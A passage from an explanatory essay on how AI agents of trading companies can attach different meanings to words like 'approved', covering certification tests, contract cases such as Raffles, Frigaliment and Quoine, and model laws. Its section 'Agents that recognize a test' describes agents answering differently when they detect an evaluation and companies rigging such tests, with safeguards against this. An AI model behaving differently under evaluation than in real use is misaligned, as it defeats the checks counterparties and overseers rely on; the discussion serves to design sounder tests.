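The agents agree on three orders and contradict each other on six. The tenth isn't an eligible comparison, so coverage is 90%. The upper bound on the contradiction rate is 86%, and "approved" fails certification.

Renegotiation would select the manufacturer's meaning, by ten positions to nine, because only its agent had an answer for the tenth order. The companies would do better to drop the word and test two replacements, "credit check passed" and "distributor has promised delivery".

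Ten events are enough to reject a term but not to certify one, because even ten comparisons without a contradiction leave an upper bound of 21% on the contradiction rate. The companies could reach 59 comparisons by varying the quantities, products and dates, but 59 variations on the first order would all produce agreement without showing that the agents share the term's meaning.

The companies could also draw events at random from past orders, as the statistics assume. A random sample would show how often the two meanings lead to different answers in practice, but it might contain few of the orders that matter. If 97% of the orders that pass the credit check also become deals, the two meanings give different answers only about 3% of the time, and "approved" could pass at a 5% threshold. If each missed mismatch costs the manufacturer an extra $9,500, as assumed earlier, a 5% rate would add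 an average of $475 to every order. The companies therefore need random events to estimate the rate and designed events to test the orders that matter. A contradiction on any designed event should be enough to withhold the certificate until someone has looked into it.

### What matching answers can hide

On the first order, both agents answer "yes", one because the customer's credit is good and the other because the distributor has accepted. The public record shows only that they agreed. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, describe the same limit in votes by groups of agents, where two decisions based on incompatible reasoning look identical if the record stores only the verdict.

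Agents can also agree on when a word applies and still disagree about what follows from it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent learns that the distributor calls an order "approved" once the customer's credit is good. It then gives the same answers as the distributor's agent to all ten questions, and the term passes, given enough events. But if the manufacturer's purchasing software still books the assembly line whenever the status changes to "approved", the certificate hasn't prevented the original failure. The companies would also have to test statements about obligations, such as "The distributor must now deliver 500 bearings", and check what each side's software does next.

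Because the protocol certifies single terms, it can miss differences in how agents interpret them in combination. In Schoenegger and colleagues' example, two agents agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". In purchasing, "approved vendor" may mean a supplier on the buyer's list, which testing "approved" and "vendor" separately would not reveal. The companies can treat such a phrase as a term of its own, but only if someone thinks to include it.

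Differences in context cause less trouble if the test events cover the contexts in which a term is used. For example, "sensitive" can mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. The term can pass if both agents make that distinction, but should fail if only one does. A test that uses only medical events would miss this difference between the agents.

### Testing many partners

The protocol compares two agents at a time, and two agents that are each certified with a third can contradict each other more often than either contradicts the third. If the distributor contradicts the manufacturer on 5% of events and the bearing maker on 5%, the manufacturer and the bearing maker could contradict each other on up to 10%.

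A market of 50 companies has 1,225 possible pairs. If each pair ran its own test, the agents would take 2,450 tests in total. With a common set of events, each agent would answer only once, and software could compare all the pairs from the public record. The companies would still have to agree on the events and on who keeps the record.

Testing a single pair of agents on "approved", "vendor" and "limit", with 59 events for each term, takes 177 answers from each agent. Language models can give these in minutes, whereas setting up an EDI connection takes weeks. As in ontology matching, companies can save effort by concentrating on the terms that control a payment, a shipment or a signature.

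### Agents that recognize a test

The certificate is of little use if an agent's answers in the test don't match how it acts in business. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly. They argue that a dishonest agent would have to recognize the certification, foresee how its answers affect what it may do later, keep up the deception across many events, and then switch back. They think current systems probably can't do this.

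That judgement already looks too optimistic. Models in late 2026 show signs of recognizing evaluations, and a list of 59 invented orders followed by the same question is easy to recognize as one. The certificate can fail if an agent reads "approved" more carefully in what looks like a test than when it processes real orders. This can happen without any plan to deceive, and the evidence doesn't show that models would plan a deception to get a word certified.

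A company could also rig the test without its agent planning to cheat. The distributor might give its agent the manufacturer's definition of "approved" for the test and the usual handbook afterward. If an agent can read the other's answers in the public record before giving its own, it can copy them. The companies could prevent this by having each agent commit to its answers with a hash before either side reveals them.

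Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and holding some events back as possible safeguards. Reid and colleagues propose a related check for detecting collusion. The tester changes only one statement in an agent's instructions, for example from "you are being evaluated" to "this is production", and sees whether the agent's behavior changes. The drawback between companies is that only the distributor can edit its agent's instructions.

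More simply, the manufacturer can compare the distributor's test answers with its later messages. Suppose the distributor's agent answered "no" to the second test order, where nobody had checked the stock, but later sends "approved" for a real order in the same state. The manufacturer may not find out until the bearings fail to arrive, but it will then have a dated record of what the agent said "approved" meant.

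## Contracts and courts: whose reading prevails

If the bearings never arrive, the manufacturer could sue the distributor and use the dated test answers as evidence of what "approved" meant. A court can enforce one company's meaning or find that the two never made a contract. Judges have faced such choices in England over a ship, in New York over a shipment of chicken, and in Singapore over cryptocurrency trades. Other legal systems may decide differently.

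### Two ships called Peerless

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (Court of Exchequer, 1864), a seller agreed to supply 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship. The seller offered only cotton from the December ship, the buyers refused it, and the seller sued.

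The seller's lawyer argued that the buyers had no defence even if they had meant the October ship. He said the ship's name mattered only because the deal would lapse if the ship sank, and that an intention the buyers had never stated couldn't change a written contract. One judge, Pollock, compared the case to buying wine from a named estate when two estates share the name.

The buyers' lawyer replied that the contract looked clear until one learned of the second ship. The lawyer argued that the court could then hear evidence of what each side had meant, and that there was no agreement if they had meant different ships. The judges stopped the argument there and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons.

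The well-known explanation that the parties' minds never met is therefore the lawyer's argument. A modern case summary, *Raffles v Wichelhaus and Another*, adds the narrower reason that the same words could objectively refer to either ship. On that view, a private misunderstanding can undo a contract only if an outsider who knew the facts would also have no good reason to prefer one meaning.

### What is chicken?

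In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), a federal court in New York did find a reason to prefer one meaning. A Swiss company had ordered frozen "chicken" in two sizes from a New York company. The larger birds turned out to be stewing chickens, and the buyer claimed that "chicken" meant young birds for broiling and frying. Dictionaries supported both meanings, so Judge Friendly turned to other evidence:

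| Buyer's argument | Judge's response |
|---|---|
| The smaller birds had to be young, so the larger ones did too | An order for apples in two sizes could be filled with two different kinds |
| The buyer's German cables used the English word "chicken" because the German "Huhn" includes stewing chickens | The buyer's go-between had told the seller that "any kind of chickens" would do |
| In the poultry trade, "chicken" meant young birds | The seller was new to the trade, and witnesses disagreed |
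| The price was closer to that of young birds | The seller would have lost money on young birds |

The first contract included 75,000 pounds of the larger birds at 33 cents a pound. Young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents a pound, so the seller would have lost $1,500 to $3,000 by supplying them. Stewing chickens cost 30 cents, which left a margin of $2,250. The contract also called for government-inspected birds, and the government's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken.

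Friendly found that the seller sincerely believed stewing chickens would satisfy the contract. That belief counted only because it matched an objective meaning of "chicken". The buyer had to prove that the contract used the word in the narrower sense and failed, so Friendly didn't need to decide what the buyer had meant.

The seller sued in *Raffles* and the buyer sued in *Frigaliment*, and both lost. When the evidence for a meaning is weak, the plaintiff is usually left with the loss.

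In the bearings order, then, the manufacturer would first have to prove that "approved" meant a promise to deliver. It could point to the distributor's terms of sale, or to earlier orders that had always shipped after the same reply. If the credit-check meaning appeared only in the distributor's internal manual, the distributor would have little objective support for it. "Vendor" is easier to settle, because an outsider reading a contract between a buyer and a seller would probably take the vendor to be the seller. A $20,000 limit with no stated period resembles the case of the two ships, because the wording favors neither a monthly limit nor a per-shipment one.

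### Trades at 250 times the market price

People made the contracts for cotton and chicken. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two computer programs made the contracts, and nobody knew about them until later. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. The events unfolded as follows:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then couldn't fetch prices from other exchanges. That program had made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with orders, so the orders gradually ran out.
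2. By April 19, few orders were left. The exchange's software used them to value the positions of two traders who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether. It calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other orders. With too few to go on, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04.
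4. The programs completed 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

Both programs gave the price the same meaning, so this wasn't a meaning mismatch. The case is relevant because Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake, and the law of mistake depends on what the other party knew. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if that party didn't know but should have, and acted unconscionably.

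Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They found that the two traders had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. They then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if the mistake had counted. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, the judges could trace the price back to its programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen.

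They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether the program was designed to exploit this. The evidence suggested that neither was the case. Boonen had lowered the fallback price from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered traders with borrowed funds.

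The majority also took into account anything the programmer, or whoever ran the program, learned before the contract was made. A company that discovers a mistake and lets its program keep trading can't rely on the programmer's earlier ignorance of it. But the judges refused to consider what the traders would have agreed to face to face, because the traders had chosen a system that gave them no final chance to review the terms.

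Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, calling computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen the trades as a fundamental error. Boonen evidently saw them that way, since he e-mailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority answered that this showed only what Boonen knew after the trades. Mance thought the majority's test demanded foresight that no programmer could have, and pointed out that the same failure could happen without carelessness, for instance if a mouse ate through a cable.

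Mance's approach seems fairer for an error this large, but it leaves a completed trade open to challenge. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. These resales show how quickly automated trades can become hard to undo, although nobody argued that the resales ruled out a reversal, and Mance would have protected innocent later buyers.

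### When no programmer chose the meaning

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. The majority's approach is hard to apply to language-model agents because often nobody decided in advance how they would interpret a word. The company that trained the distributor's model never considered bearings. The distributor's staff may have written a handbook without defining "approved", leaving the agent to work out a meaning from the handbook and the manufacturer's message.

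The approach still works if a person knew about the problem. If the distributor's sales manager learns how customers read "approved" and leaves the agent running to profit from it, the manager's knowledge counts just as the programmer's would.

If nobody at the distributor has thought about the word, there is no such knowledge to find. A company could then benefit from never reading its agent's messages, unless the court decided that it should have known. It is also unclear how a court would treat a line in an agent's written reasoning such as "The customer will probably take this as a promise," which resembles an employee's memo except that no employee wrote or read it.

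Mance's test is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything at the time. Suppose the distributor's agent misreads a price of $14.50 as 14.50 cents and offers 500 bearings for $72.50 instead of $7,250. Any reasonable buyer would recognize an error. But "approved" looks normal whichever way one reads it, so a reasonable trader would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Neither approach in *Quoine* would help much with that mismatch, and a court would have to weigh objective evidence, as Judge Friendly did.

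### A model law for automated contracts

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting that explicitly covers non-deterministic systems. The commission adopted the text in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for lawmakers and judges (UNCITRAL, 2025). In December 2024, the General Assembly recommended the model law to all countries in a resolution that passed without a vote (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). It has no legal force until a country enacts it.

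| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | A contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it |
| 7 | An automated action belongs to whoever the parties' agreed procedure identifies, or otherwise to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result doesn't change this |
| 8 (optional) | A party can't rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected |

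Under Article 7, the distributor couldn't disown the $72.50 offer by blaming its agent. Target's terms treat customers' agents the same way. Article 7 settles whose action the offer was, and other law determines the consequences. If the country had enacted Article 8, the manufacturer probably couldn't hold the distributor to the price, because the distributor couldn't reasonably have expected the offer and the manufacturer should have realized that.

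The model law is less helpful for "approved". The distributor expected its agent to send that word after a credit check, but it didn't expect the manufacturer's interpretation. Article 8 doesn't cover that interpretation, because it addresses unexpected actions by a system.

The model law also leaves the disagreement in *Quoine* open. Its drafters considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party used it, but decided to leave the matter to judges. Article 8 doesn't specify when the other party must have known that an action was unexpected, so lawyers could still argue over an e-mail sent the next morning.

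UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce have become law in more than 100 jurisdictions, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The Commonwealth has written its own model law to speed up adoption of UNCITRAL's newer texts. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* lists automated contracting among the subjects of those newer texts.

### Contract terms that don't wait for legislation

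Companies can adopt similar rules by contract while they wait for legislation, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect to take time. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* contains the terms they drafted for a joint project of the European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL. ELI has not yet approved the draft, which dates from May. In 2025 it adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants, which cover both the supply of an assistant and the contracts it makes.

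The 2026 draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them can decide a dispute. Suppose a framework agreement lets agents place orders of up to $10,000 and allows each company to set a lower limit for its own agent. The manufacturer sets a limit of $5,000, but its agent orders bearings for $7,250.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | The $7,250 order |
|---|---|
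| Falls outside the contract's own limits | Expected, because it is under $10,000 |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably expected, because it is an ordinary order |
| Departs from the settings the user chose under the contract | Unexpected, because it is over $5,000 |

The third definition could free the manufacturer from the order because of a setting the distributor never saw. A seller should therefore accept this definition only if it can see the buyer's settings.

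The draft also gives companies four ways to handle an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the outcome doesn't bind the company whose system produced it. In another, that company must object promptly and the two sides review the action together. The other two require a company that doesn't want to be bound to give prompt notice, but only one specifies that the company is bound if it doesn't. That version seems best for trade between agents because both sides know what silence means. Brokers didn't know that when NASDAQ's confirmations failed to arrive.

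### Controls that companies can agree on

Unexpected-outcome terms deal with agents that behave strangely. The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, written for the Australian government, is more useful for agents that behave normally but attach different meanings to a word. They list semantic divergence as a risk factor whenever organizations exchange information without a common vocabulary, and include status flags, units and deadlines among the things that can diverge. They describe the resulting failure as a silent miscommunication at a handoff between organizations.

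They recommend several controls for companies that trade under a shared framework:

- **An agreed vocabulary.** The agreement defines important terms, such as "delivery" or "authorise payment".
- **Joint evaluation.** The companies test their agents together, ideally in a shared environment that resembles real use. The certification test for "approved" is one form this could take.
- **A dispute clause.** The agreement establishes which reading is authoritative, so that two companies can't block a remedy by each insisting that its own agent acted correctly.
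- **Enforced schemas.** The shared system requires every agent to use the same message format.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that agents using the same schema can still mean different things by what they put in its fields, so enforcing a schema does little to prevent mismatches without an agreed vocabulary.

All four controls also depend on an agreement that binds both companies. Reid and colleagues treat open environments, where agents meet with no common authority, as a separate and harder case. Two agents there could still exchange definitions before ordering.

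### A definitions clause

An agreed vocabulary can be short. The pump manufacturer, called Harbor Pumps in the sample EDI order, and its supplier, Midland Bearings, could sign this clause:

> 1. "Approved" means that Midland has accepted the order and must deliver the goods by the date stated in it. "Credit cleared" means only that a credit check has been passed, which creates no duty to deliver.
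> 2. "Vendor" means Midland, even if another company made the goods.
> 3. "Limit" means $20,000 in total for all automatic restocking shipments that leave Midland's warehouse in one calendar month, before tax and freight.
> 4. These meanings apply to every message between the companies' agents and override any definitions in either company's manuals.

The clause would settle some disputes but not others:

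| Dispute | Does the clause settle it? |
|---|---|
| Midland's agent sends "approved" after only a credit check | Yes. Midland owes the bearings |
| The agent sends "confirmed" instead | No. The clause doesn't define "confirmed" |
| Midland and the bearing maker each refuse to pay for returns | Yes, as far as Harbor is concerned. Midland pays |
| A bearing is noisy, and the companies disagree about whether it is defective | No |
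| Midland ships goods worth $12,000 and then $9,000 in November | Partly. The total is $1,000 too high, but Harbor may or may not have the right to refuse the whole second shipment |
| A shipment leaves on November 30 and arrives on December 2 | Yes. It counts toward November |
| Harbor's agent wants to pay an unchecked seller on a marketplace | No. Harbor needs a separate definition of "vendor" for that |

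If Midland never updates its software, its agent will keep sending "approved" after a credit check, and Harbor's assembly line will still stand idle for lack of bearings. Harbor would have a strong claim for its losses, but to prevent the failure, the companies would have to check that each agent and the software behind it follow the clause.

They also need to put the definitions where a court will treat them as part of the contract. Quoine had a term that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", which would have covered a price 250 times too high. But it had posted the term in a risk statement on its website about four weeks before the trades, and the court held that users hadn't received sufficient notice for it to become part of their contract. A definition that Midland published only on a linked page could fail for the same reason. Harbor's agent might read the page, but a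 court would still have to decide whether that counted as notice to Harbor.

### Agreeing beforehand or dividing the loss afterward

Whether a clause is worth writing depends on how often the companies trade. Suppose it costs $1,000 in legal fees and prevents the $9,500 in extra losses assumed earlier for a missed mismatch. For a single order, it pays off only if the chance of such a loss is above about 10.5%. Over 100 orders, the chance per order needs to be only about 0.11%. If agents could draft and agree on a standard clause for $50, the threshold for a single order would fall to about 0.53%. EDI partners made similar arrangements through trading partner agreements, but mostly for relationships they expected to last.

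Without a clause, the companies depend on the courts, which are slow and expensive. The appeal in *Quoine* ended almost three years after the trades, and the trial court had yet to decide the damages. Few companies would go through that for a $7,250 order, even with signed mandates as evidence, so the company that first took the loss would usually bear it.

The rules courts apply still influence what companies do before a dispute. A rule that placed the loss on the company with the private meaning would give the distributor a reason to replace "approved" with "credit cleared". It could make that change once for all its customers, while each customer would otherwise have to ask every supplier what the word meant. The manufacturer should still have to act sensibly. Its claim would be weak if its agent ignored the distributor's published terms explaining that approved orders await a stock check.

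A cancellation window combines the two approaches. Reid and colleagues suggest one for high-value commitments that an agent obtained by exploiting a counterparty, but it could also help with honest misreadings. Suppose either company may cancel within 24 hours. Two hours after the agent sends "approved", the distributor's clerk finds only 200 bearings in stock and cancels. The manufacturer then pays another supplier $500 more instead of losing $10,000 to an idle assembly line.

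The window works only if a person or program checks the order against the actual stock in time. Both sides must also avoid doing anything irreversible before it closes. Quoine noticed its error within a day, but B2C2's program had already resold part of the bitcoin.
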